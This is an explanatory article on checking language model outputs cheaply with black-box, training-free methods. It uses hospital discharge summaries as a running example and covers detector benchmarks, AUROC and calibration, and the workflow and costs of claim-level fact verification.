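# Checking language model outputs cheaply, without training or access to model weights

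## What can be checked when a model returns only text

Many organisations that use a language model do not run it themselves. They send text to a provider through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and receive text back. Some replies contain errors, which tend to read as smoothly as the text around them, so somebody has to decide which replies to rely on. A careful expert can judge any single reply, but the expert's time soon costs more than the model saves. Researchers have therefore developed faster checks. Some need the model's internal numbers or a detector trained on thousands of examples, but others need only the text, so an organisation that rents its model can use them straight away.

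*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at the University Medical Centre Groningen, a Dutch academic hospital, on patients discharged in one week of April 2025. The hospital used a tool built by Epic, its electronic health record supplier, that sends a patient's notes to OpenAI's model GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud and returns an account of the hospital stay for the discharge summary. The accounts averaged 124 words. Hospital staff had the notes that went in and the text that came out, but they could not replace the model, which Epic had chosen. Epic also wrote the prompt, the standing instructions sent with the notes, and keeps its exact wording proprietary. The tool produced each summary once, on fixed settings, so there was no second version to compare. OpenAI keeps the model's weights, the learned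 numbers that determine its behaviour.

Two clinicians judged each of 292 model-written summaries alongside one that a physician had written for the same patient, without knowing which was which. Both said they would trust the model's summary for routine clinical use in 249 cases, only one did in 34, and neither did in 9. For the physicians' summaries, the figures were 279, 13 and 0. The clinicians noticed no invented facts in the model's summaries, but they didn't have the full patient record, so they could have missed a plausible invention. In routine use, the hospital now requires a physician to review and edit every draft. This is the safe choice, but it means reading about seven summaries for every one that at least one of two clinicians would question. A cheap check would be useful if it could identify those doubtful summaries so that physicians could review them first.

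Other customers have slightly more access. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London, where the team called GPT-4 through a private connection and wrote the prompt themselves. Staff with this access still can't see the weights, but they can repeat a request, reword it, or pass the answer to another model. Most text-only checks depend on being able to do these things.

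Current models reason at length before they answer, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not show customers the original reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a reply includes at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. Anthropic's newest models omit the summary by default, and no setting returns the original. OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens (words or fragments of words) and reports how many the model used, but its API does not show them.

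### What a check may read

Researchers sort checks by how much access each check needs to the *generator*, the model whose output is being checked. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 error detectors on the same outputs, uses three levels of access.

A *black-box check* uses only text. For example, the checker can ask the generator how confident it is, or compare several answers to the same question. A *grey-box check* also uses the probabilities that the generator assigned to its tokens, which only some APIs return. If the generator writes "40 mg" in a summary, a low probability for a token in that dose can be a sign that the dose is a guess. A *white-box check* uses the generator's internal computations, such as its hidden states (the intermediate results at each layer). In practice, this requires a copy of the model on hardware that the checker controls.

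The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinctions, but the labels are not standard. *UQLM* (2025), a software toolkit, classes methods that use word probabilities as "white-box", while noting that they work with any API that exposes those probabilities. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses only two levels and also classes these methods as white-box. Someone who skips every method labelled white-box may therefore miss one that their API supports.

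Whether a check is black-box depends only on its access to the generator, so a black-box check can still run a second model and read all of that model's internal values. Wang and Zhang note that this applies to *entailment models*, which take two pieces of text and estimate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. These models compare finished answers, so they don't need access to the generator's internals.

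### What "training-free" permits

A check is *training-free* if nobody trains or fine-tunes a model for it, though it may use an existing model unchanged. For example, one detector in *OpenHalDet* uses a public entailment model to measure how strongly new answers from the generator contradict each sentence of the original answer. The entailment model was trained to compare sentences in general, not to catch this generator's errors, so *OpenHalDet* classes the detector as training-free. It classes another detector as trained because that one fits a statistical classifier to the generator's hidden states on a portion of the benchmark set aside for training.

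Setting a threshold is also allowed here, because it fits one number and doesn't change the model. Li and colleagues state a stricter rule, which lists calibration of an added component together with training. Suppose a hospital takes 50 old summaries, has a physician mark each as right or wrong, runs the check on all of them and picks the score above which it will accept a summary. Fifty examples give only an imprecise estimate of how well the check works. If ten of the 50 summaries are wrong, a check that misses a quarter of all wrong outputs would still stop all ten, and so look perfect, about one time in 18.

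A method that needs no access to the generator's internals may still need training, and vice versa. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, feed text from any generator, including closed ones, to a small open model and look for signs of error in the small model's activations. They need only the generator's text, but they trained their detector on 72,135 samples. EigenScore, another method in *OpenHalDet*, needs no training but requires the generator's hidden states.

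### True, or supported by the source

"Verifying" an output can mean checking whether it is true or whether a given source supports it. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) produced cases where the two answers differ. They scripted five medical consultations in Spanish and English, planted 20 mistakes in the interpreter's lines, and played the recordings to two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12, or 9 and 11 excluding borderline cases.

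The result of a check depends on which source the notes are compared with. In one scene a patient complains of an itching throat, the interpreter says "burning", and both notes record a burning throat. A check against the interpreter's English would find full support for this false statement. In another scene the interpreter leaves out that a child wheezes, but one scribe includes it from the Spanish. The same check would find no support for that true statement. A checker that also had the Spanish would have got both right.

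Splitting an output into *claims*, statements that can each be true or false on their own, makes it easier to check. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes claims that a reference supports, claims that it contradicts, and claims that it neither supports nor contradicts. A *faithfulness* standard flags every claim the reference doesn't support, while a *factual correctness* standard flags only claims that are untrue or that the reference contradicts, so it allows true additions. There is a case for using the stricter faithfulness standard on discharge summaries, because a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the notes is worth rechecking even if it turns out to be right.

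Researchers define "hallucination" differently. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves it for text that departs from the user's input or the model's training data, and uses "factuality" for agreement with real-world facts. Under these definitions, a model that accurately repeats outdated training data makes a factual error without hallucinating. Other researchers call both failings hallucination, so an accuracy figure for "hallucination detection" is hard to interpret without knowing what the labellers compared the outputs with.

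A provider can also answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one it bills for. A user cannot detect such a swap from any single response, and *API-TAIL* (2026) treats detecting these swaps as a separate auditing problem.

### How to score a check

Most cheap checks return a score, which should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. The table shows ten invented outputs, the score a check gave each one, and an expert's later verdict.

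| Output | Score | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | correct |
| B | 0.90 | correct |
| C | 0.85 | wrong |
| D | 0.80 | correct |
| E | 0.75 | correct |
| F | 0.60 | correct |
| G | 0.55 | wrong |
| H | 0.40 | wrong |
| I | 0.30 | correct |
| J | 0.20 | wrong |

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct output scores above a random wrong one. Six correct and four wrong outputs make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong output. Two correct outputs score above wrong output C, five above G, five above H and all six above J, so 18 of the 24 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. The text-only checks in *OpenHalDet* averaged between 61% and 68%, depending on which of four fairly small generators wrote the outputs.

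*Calibration* is how closely a check's scores match the fraction of outputs that are correct. If the check is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are correct. In symbols, perfect calibration means Pr(correct | score = p) = p for every p. Ten outputs are too few to test each score separately, so we group them by score. The top five average 0.85, and four of them (80%) are correct. The bottom five average 0.41, and two (40%) are correct. The check is slightly overconfident, by five percentage points in the upper group and one in the lower.

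A check can rank outputs well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score in the table leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 75%, but the top group's average score falls to about 0.43 even though 80% of its outputs are correct. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite example, a check that assigns every output the same score, equal to the overall share of correct outputs. In the table, all ten outputs would score 0.6. The scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking, because every pair would be tied and the AUROC would fall to 50%.

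Neither measure yields a decision. For that, the user needs a threshold, which can lead to two kinds of mistake. The *false acceptance rate* is the number of wrong outputs that the check accepts, divided by the total number of wrong outputs. The *false rejection rate* is the number of correct outputs that it rejects, divided by the total number of correct outputs. Statisticians call these mistakes type-I and type-II errors, as do Kiyani and colleagues. If the check accepts every output scoring 0.7 or higher, it accepts C, one of the four wrong outputs, so the false acceptance rate is 25%. It rejects F and I, two of the six correct outputs, so the false rejection rate is 33%. With a threshold of 0.5, the rates are 50% and 17%; at 0.9, they are 0% and 67%. AUROC summarises the ranking across all thresholds, which is useful for comparing checks, but a hospital worried about a wrong dose needs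 to know the false acceptance rate at the threshold it will use.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts. Users rely on the accepted outputs, so they also need to know what share of those is wrong. At a threshold of 0.7, the check accepts five outputs, of which one, or 20%, is wrong. With a generator that errs more often, this share would rise even if the false acceptance rate stayed at 25%.

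### Cheap checks and strong verifiers

Kiyani and colleagues describe two roles. A *cheap check*, which they call a weak verifier, returns a score between 0 and 1. A *strong verifier* returns a yes or a no, and its answer counts as final. The strong verifier may be a physician with the patient's notes open, a test suite for a piece of software, or an agent that searches for evidence on every claim in a report. A physician who reads only the summary, as the reviewers in Groningen did, is closer to a cheap check, even though a physician's time is expensive. Running a program once on a sample input is also closer to a cheap check, because it is quick and tests only a small part of the program's behaviour.

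With both verifiers available, the user can accept an output, reject it or *escalate* it to the strong verifier. Suppose the user of the ten outputs accepts those scoring at least 0.9, rejects those below 0.35 and escalates the rest. A and B are accepted, I and J are rejected, and the expert, acting as the strong verifier, examines the other six. Escalated outputs count towards neither error rate, because the strong verifier decides them. The false acceptance rate is then 0% and the false rejection rate is 17% (only I is wrongly rejected), and the expert has read six outputs instead of ten.

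All of these figures are calculated as if the strong verifier were always right. In practice it is only the best judge available. The two clinicians in Groningen, for example, disagreed about 34 of the model's 292 summaries. Benchmarks often use a weaker judge. Li and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, label the outputs in *OpenHalDet* by comparing them with reference answers, so an AUROC of 68% there measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini's labels, including any that a human expert would reject.

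## Why avoid training and weights, and what accuracy that costs

A hospital that rents its language model could choose from more checks if it ran an open model on its own machines, or if it paid physicians to grade a few thousand old summaries and trained a detector on those grades. The reasons for avoiding these steps are mostly practical, and some are weaker than they seem.

### What providers let customers see

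According to *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026), the closed models that dominate commercial use, such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, give customers little internal evidence of a likely error, and even token probabilities are increasingly unavailable for recent models.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that as of late November 2026, customers can get token probabilities only by turning reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow this, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, do not. Grey-box checks therefore still work on some models, but only with probabilities for answers written without reasoning. Using the temperature setting, which controls how much repeated answers vary, also requires turning reasoning off. With reasoning on, customers can still send a request five times, but they can't use temperature to adjust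 how much the answers vary.

Some customers lost access to token probabilities when they moved to newer models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer wrote that switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini meant deleting the request for these probabilities, and asked for other ways to score confidence. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quoted the API's error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

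Fine-tuning is also becoming less available. Some researchers have trained a generator to state its confidence more accurately or to decline questions it can't answer, but a customer of a closed model can do this only through the provider's fine-tuning service. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On July 2 it cut off those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and after January 6, 2027 no self-service customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

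### Short-lived models

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It will shut down GPT-5, dated August 2025, on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. GPT-5.1 will have lasted about as long when it is shut down in April 2027. OpenAI will remove GPT-4o, the model used for the Groningen discharge summaries, from its own API on January 14, 2027, but the hospital's tool uses Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft sets its own retirement dates.

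A detector that takes hidden states as input needs retraining for each new model, because the same position in two models' hidden states doesn't carry the same information. A detector trained on the text of answers is more likely to work on a new model without retraining.

Even with a training-free check, the customer has to grade a fresh sample and reset the threshold when the model changes. A confidence threshold of 0.8 may suit one model but be far too lenient for a successor whose stated confidence is 0.95 on nearly every output. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models before switching, and customers could grade the new model's outputs from that test. Grading 100 outputs is still much less work than grading the thousands that a trained checker might need.

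### Labels, privacy and independence

Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled answers, which limits it to tasks that a program can grade. A program can't grade discharge summaries. In Groningen, at least one clinician had doubts about 43 of the model's 292 summaries. To collect 500 doubtful examples at that rate, the clinicians would have to grade about 3,400 summaries. The better the generator, the more outputs someone has to read to find enough errors. Hayes and colleagues had the same problem, and favoured benchmarks on which strong models get between 20% and 80% of the questions right.

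Hospitals, law firms and banks may also be barred from giving their documents to whoever trains the detector. Doing without training only partly solves this, because some methods send the documents to a second company's model. Asking the generator to rate its confidence, or running a small entailment model in-house, sends them to nobody new.

A stronger argument for avoiding training and weights is independence from the provider. An auditor with an ordinary account can repeat requests and compare the answers without the provider's cooperation. Customers who rely on a provider's own tools can lose them. For example, OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, which customers used to grade outputs, to shut down on November 30, 2026, and directed them to another tool.

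People who rely on a wrong output may also be held responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, but this black-box check wrongly confirmed that it was. The court relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry. This requirement dates from 1983 and applies whether or not the lawyer used AI.

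In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for wrong information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, but the reasoning would apply to one. Neither decision prescribes a method of checking or a level of accuracy, but both put the duty on the party that used the output, which often has only the text to work with.

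### What the restrictions cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues built their benchmark, *OpenHalDet*, from 17 datasets: eight for question answering, two for arithmetic word problems, two for programming, and one each for summarisation, answers based on retrieved documents, scientific theorems, tool calls and multilingual reading. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (weights) answered the questions. Each model also generated five extra answers per question, with some randomness, for the detectors that compare answers. Li and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and excluded "I don't know" answers.

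Three of the 16 detectors are black-box, five are grey-box and eight are white-box, counting two versions of one black-box detector separately. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the datasets.

| Generator | Black-box average | Grey-box average | White-box average | Best black-box | Best grey-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.07 | 66.47 | 65.91 | 69.25 | 68.41 | 75.45 |
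| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.64 | 67.76 | 69.05 | 71.93 | 73.19 | 78.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.56 | 64.61 | 64.97 | 62.48 | 71.77 | 75.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.79 | 65.16 | 65.75 | 62.72 | 70.59 | 75.67 |

Family averages are a poor guide to how much access matters, because a customer deploys one detector and the white-box family contains some very weak ones. On Llama-3.2-3B the three averages are within a point of each other, but the three best white-box detectors, MIND, SAPLMA and PRISM, average 74.0%, while the other five average 61.1%. The weakest, CCS, scores 56.67%.

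MIND takes the hidden state at the answer's final token and the average hidden state over the whole answer, both from the generator's last layer. A small neural network turns these into a probability that the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues list MIND as unsupervised, which was its original design, but they trained their version on answers labelled correct or wrong.

Choosing the best of eight detectors after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit of access. A fairer test is to pick MIND in advance and use it on every model. MIND still beats the best black-box detector each time, by about 4 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 6 on Llama-3.2-3B, 12 on Qwen3-8B and 13 on Qwen3-14B.

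Those gains could come from access to the weights or from training. EigenScore is the only white-box detector in the benchmark that needs no training. It measures how much the hidden states differ across repeated answers, and it averages between 61% and 65%, below the best black-box detector on all four models. This is only one detector, but it suggests that access to the weights helps little unless someone trains a detector on the information it provides. Training doesn't guarantee gains either, since ICR Probe, which also learned from labelled answers, stays between 58% and 62%.

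Token probabilities help on some models without any training. In self-evaluation, the generator judges whether its own answer is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to "correct". On the two Qwen models, self-evaluation beats the best black-box detector by about 8 and 9 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, no grey-box detector beats the best black-box one. So a customer whose provider withholds token probabilities may lose a lot of accuracy or none, depending on the model.

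A few points of AUROC can make a large practical difference. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow bell curves of the same width, and the user sets the threshold so that 10% of wrong outputs get through. The check would then accept about 28% of correct outputs with an AUROC of 69%, and about 38% with an AUROC of 75%. For Qwen3-8B, where the best black-box detector reaches only 62%, it would accept about 20%. The user would have to discard the other correct outputs or send them to a person for review.

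### Where the gap opens and closes

The gap varies with the task. For tool calls, where the model chooses a function and fills in its inputs, the best trained probes score between 88% and 93%, while the best black-box detectors score between 69% and 79%. For multilingual reading on the two Llama models, a black-box detector that compares answers does slightly better than MIND.

Every detector struggled with one-sentence summaries of documents, and none reached 70% on any of the four models. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best result was 69.98%, from a black-box detector that looks for contradictions between repeated summaries. The best white-box detector reached 62.41%. On the other three models, a trained probe did best, at 66% to 68%. These summaries are much simpler than a hospital's, so the results are weak evidence of how well any of the detectors would do on a discharge summary. Still, they give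 a hospital little reason to expect that access to the weights would solve its problem.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on Llama-3.3-70B, using seven of the datasets. The best probe, again MIND, averages 79.6%, and the best black-box detector, stated confidence, averages 70.7%, so the gap remains on the larger model. Stated confidence was the weakest black-box detector on Llama-3.2-3B.

The benchmark gives trained detectors an advantage over training-free ones, because each trained detector learned from the same datasets that supplied its test questions. A customer with a new kind of document would have to label their own training set to get comparable results, or accept an unknown loss of accuracy.

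The reported scores of weak detectors are probably inflated too. None of the AUROC figures for individual tasks falls below 50%, although many are close to it. With so many near-random results, some should fall below 50%. Li and colleagues mention a common rule for deciding which direction of a score means "wrong", and it probably reverses detectors that rank outputs backwards. A customer with no labelled outputs wouldn't know when to reverse a detector.

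All the generators in the benchmark are open. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can measure how much accuracy their customers give up by not having the weights.

### Training on text alone

Hayes and colleagues kept the training and did without the weights. They collected 32,419 answers to questions from 20 benchmarks, written by seven models that include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3. They labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to predict the label from the question and the answer. Their detector, Pinocchio, chooses between two tokens, "i" for incorrect and "ii" for correct. Its score comes from the logits z, the raw scores that the small model gives those tokens before it turns them into probabilities:

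P(correct) = exp(z_ii) / (exp(z_i) + exp(z_ii))

If the logit for "ii" is higher by 1, the score is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the score is 0.95. This takes one run of the small model over the text (a single forward pass) and no extra computation by the generator.

Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 86.2% on new questions answered by the same seven models. The generators' stated confidence reached 61% in a comparison on 1,953 answers, or 65% when combined with answer length. Hayes and colleagues also tested checks that compare repeated answers, using Llama-3.1-8B as the generator. These checks were close to guessing on hard reasoning questions but worked as expected on easy ones with short answers.

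Some of Pinocchio's accuracy comes from recognising hard questions. When the researchers compared only answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others wrongly, the AUROC fell to 73%. Within a single benchmark it averages 79%, ranging from 96% on LiveBench, a collection of regularly updated tasks, to 56% on the image questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. The detector also receives the names of the benchmark and the generator, and without them its overall AUROC drops from 86% to 81%. A customer's own documents don't come from a benchmark and may all be of similar difficulty, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well the detector would work on them.

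Pinocchio weakens the argument that each new model makes a trained detector obsolete. Its AUROC averaged 81.4% on 13 models that were absent from its training data. It scored 80.4% on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after training ended. The variety of the training data mattered a great deal. When Hayes and colleagues trained it only on answers from the four strongest models, its AUROC averaged 65% over 11 unseen models. Adding answers from three weaker models raised that average to 81%.

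Pinocchio's scores carry over to new models less well than its ranking does. For four unseen open models, the scores differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 26 percentage points. Refitting the scores on 100 labelled answers cut the gap to 6 points. A customer who downloads Pinocchio doesn't have to train a model, but still needs some labelled answers.

Pinocchio's design also rules out some uses. It was trained only on English, and it takes at most 1,500 characters of the question and 800 of the answer. An average Groningen summary would roughly fit the answer limit, but the patient's notes would exceed the question limit, so Pinocchio couldn't compare the two. It also can't identify which part of an answer is wrong. When Hayes and colleagues tried it on individual steps of a model's reasoning, the AUROC was 53%. In their "healthcare" test, a threshold of 0.9 accepted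 27% of answers, of which 4.1% were wrong. The questions came from chemistry, science and general-knowledge benchmarks, and Hayes and colleagues describe the result as illustrative, not clinical evidence.

### Training without labels

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, train a detector without telling it which answers are right. Their method, DisAAD, works in these steps:

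1. Send the generator 100 prompts, half from the task in question and half from general conversation, and collect ten answers to each.
2. Fine-tune a small open model, the proxy, to write similar answers. At the same time, train another small model to tell the proxy's answers from the generator's. Stop when it no longer can.
3. Run each new answer from the generator through the proxy, and record the proxy's logits at every token.

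The method then uses the logits to measure doubt. At each token, it keeps the K highest logits, sets any negative ones to zero, and treats the results, α₁ to α_K, as amounts of evidence for the K candidate tokens. It measures the lack of evidence as EU = K / Σ(α_k + 1). If K is 10, EU is 0.1 when the evidence adds up to 90 and 0.5 when it adds up to 10. Another quantity, AU, is high when the evidence is spread evenly over several candidates. The reliability of a token is −AU × EU, and the score for the answer is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

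With GPT-4 as the generator, DisAAD's AUROC averages 73.2% on three sets of questions, compared with 62.0% for the best of five methods that use repeated answers. The difference is 11 percentage points, and the 18.2% improvement that Cui and colleagues report is relative. They say the proxy, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, is about 1% of GPT-4's size, but OpenAI has never published that size.

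Most of the improvement may not need training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the trained proxy scores 80.8% and the best method using repeated answers scores 66%. The same Llama model scores 77.8% without being trained to imitate GPT-4, which accounts for about four-fifths of the gain. With two other generators, the training adds between 2 and 3 points. Running an answer through an unmodified open model requires no training and no access to the generator's weights, so on this evidence avoiding training loses very little accuracy. However, Cui and colleagues make the comparison only on TruthfulQA, and GPT-4 is far behind current models.

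DisAAD doesn't need anyone to grade answers, which suits a hospital or a law firm. But each proxy imitates one model, so the customer has to collect new answers and train the proxy again when the provider replaces that model. Pinocchio needs many labels but may work on the new model straight away.

### When each restriction is worth keeping

An organisation that already runs an open model and can grade its outputs with a program has little reason to avoid training or using the model's weights. For example, a company whose model makes thousands of similar tool calls a day could collect labels with little effort and train a probe on the model's hidden states.

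Switching from a closed model to an open one just to get a better check is harder to justify, because the open model may make more mistakes. The switch is worthwhile only if the open model is nearly as accurate as the closed one. Suppose the closed model gets 5% of 1,000 outputs wrong and the open model 15%, and the user will tolerate five wrong outputs among those accepted. Under the bell-curve assumption, a check with an AUROC of 69% on the closed model would accept about 270 correct outputs. A check with an AUROC of 75% on the open model would accept only about 165, because it has three times as many errors to reject. If the open model also got only 5% wrong, its check would accept about 360 correct outputs.

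Customers who stay with a closed model still have to decide whether to use a trained detector. An existing detector is worth trying on short English questions if the customer can label about 100 outputs to test it and adjust its scores. Training a new one makes sense when the task is stable and labels are cheap. With 2,000 labelled answers, Pinocchio already reached 91% of its full AUROC.

The Groningen hospital has none of these advantages. Epic chose the hospital's model, the notes are too long for Pinocchio, and each label takes a clinician's time. The realistic option is a training-free check on the text. The hospital would have to grade some of its own summaries to find out whether the check is good enough to use.

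## How a strong verifier checks a whole document, and what it costs

A cheap check is worth using only if the careful alternative costs too much. For factual text, the usual automated alternative splits the document into claims, rewrites each one to make sense alone, searches for evidence, judges each claim against that evidence and combines the verdicts. It needs only the generator's text, so a customer can run it on the output of any model, open or closed.

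### The procedure on one paragraph

Suppose a model writes this:

> Albert Einstein was born in Ulm in 1879. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1922 for his theory of relativity. He moved to Princeton in 1933, which was a wise decision.

A language model usually does the splitting. Here it should produce five claims:

1. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm.
2. Albert Einstein was born in 1879.
3. Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1922.
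4. Albert Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity.
5. Albert Einstein moved to Princeton in 1933.

The remark about a wise decision is left out because no source could confirm or refute it. Some systems keep such remarks. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that an earlier verifier called SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim to check. SAFE also extracted four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place," from a text about one museum. Overlapping claims cost money to check, and the final score counts the same fact several times.

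Splitting can also lose part of the meaning. One sentence in the same study says that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A verifier can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without checking whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

In claims 3 to 5, the model has replaced "He" with a name. Otherwise, a search for "He moved to Princeton in 1933" would return pages about other people. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that left pronouns in place. That did little harm when every text was a biography of a known person, but it fails on other documents. Some claims stay vague even after rewriting. Song and colleagues mention a claim that a systematic review on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019, which nobody can check without knowing which review is meant.

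Next, Song and colleagues' own system, VeriScore, sends each claim to Google as a query and keeps the title, link and snippet (the few lines of text under the link) of up to ten results. This works when some page states the fact in one sentence, but fails when the evidence is spread over a long document or nobody has written the fact down in that form. One claim in their study was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No snippet mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era, so VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported, although it may be true.

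Reading more snippets doesn't solve this. In *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of the unsupported sentences when given ten snippets per sentence, and 89% when given 20. A second, narrower search on the parts that the first had left open cut the figure to 48%, but it also raised the share of supported sentences that the verifier rejected from about 5% to 11%.

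The judge, usually another language model, then compares each claim with its evidence. Claim 4 is false, because the Nobel committee cited Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect. Claim 3 is harder to judge because Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, and web pages mention both years. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this claim as an example of one that looks familiar and is easy to misjudge.

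Most systems label a claim "unsupported" both when the evidence contradicts it and when the evidence leaves it open. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 176, contradicted nine and left 135 open. So an "unsupported" claim in these studies was usually neither confirmed nor contradicted by the search, and it may well be true.

The last step combines the verdicts into one result, usually the percentage of claims that are supported. For the Einstein paragraph, this is 80% or 60%, depending on the verdict on claim 3. Every claim counts equally, so a wrong dose in a discharge summary would lower the score no more than a wrong ward number.

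Someone who has to accept or reject the whole document might instead reject it if any claim fails. This rule can reject many fully correct documents, even when the judge is rarely wrong about a single claim. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of each other, a document with 23 claims, all true, would pass only 0.95²³, or 31%, of the time.

### From FActScore to present systems

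Min and colleagues had freelancers check model-written biographies against Wikipedia, one "atomic fact" at a time. The freelancers found support for 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. Biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the model that wrote them, and each biography cost $4 to check. The researchers then automated the work, using one model to split the text into facts, a retrieval program to fetch Wikipedia passages, and another model to judge each fact. With the best settings for each biography-writing model, the automated score came within two percentage points of the human score.

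The score is an average over many facts, so wrongly accepted facts and wrongly rejected ones cancel out. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their program is less reliable on individual facts. It can rank models by accuracy, but it is less useful to a hospital that needs to know which sentence in a particular summary is wrong.

SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which extended the method to other subjects. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones. It can write up to five search queries for each remaining claim. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a single claim can take 13 calls: two to rewrite it and test its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to judge. VeriScore (2024) is simpler. It extracts only claims that can be checked against a source, gives the extracting model the neighbouring sentences so that it can fill in names,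 and searches once per claim. Three human raters preferred its extracted claims to those from SAFE 93% of the time.

VeriScore is still slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VeriFastScore* that a typical reply of 14 sentences yields 23 claims and takes about 100 seconds to check, with 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to judge them. Their faster version, VeriFastScore, searches once per sentence and gives all the results to a small model, which extracts and judges every claim in one pass. This cut the time spent on model calls from 83 seconds to under 10. However, the small model needed training, because GPT-4o could not do the combined task from a prompt with three examples. The training used VeriScore's verdicts, including the wrong ones. In the setting it was built for, VeriFastScore agreed with VeriScore on 66% of claims, disagreed on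 18% and missed 15%.

Two later systems save effort by varying how they check claims. FaStFact (2025) uses the judging model's own knowledge where it can and searches the web for the rest. ElementCheck (2026) lists the people, places and things in each sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects. If short chains of links connect them all, the model judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately and searches again for the ones it can't settle. Neither system requires training.

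The original design is still widely used. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as its main measure of accuracy. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, extracts claims and writes search queries for each. It also opens web pages instead of relying on snippets, and counts the pages a report cites among the main evidence. Some newer systems, such as the one in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), first check claims with a small entailment model, which takes little compute, and send only the unclear ones to a language model.

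### What the cost depends on

The cost of checking one document is roughly

Cost = E + n × (s × p + r × a + w × b)

where

- E is the cost of extracting the claims;
- n is the number of claims;
- s is the number of searches per claim, and p is the price of a search;
- r is the number of tokens the model reads per claim, and a is the price of reading one;
- w is the number of tokens the model writes per claim, and b is the price of writing one.

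Suppose a search costs 2.5 cents, reading costs $3 per million tokens and writing costs $15 per million. If the verifier searches once, reads 1,000 tokens and writes 100 for each claim, each claim costs 2.5 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 2.95 cents. Checking the five Einstein claims costs about 15 cents, and checking a reply with 23 claims costs about 68 cents, not including the cost of extracting the claims.

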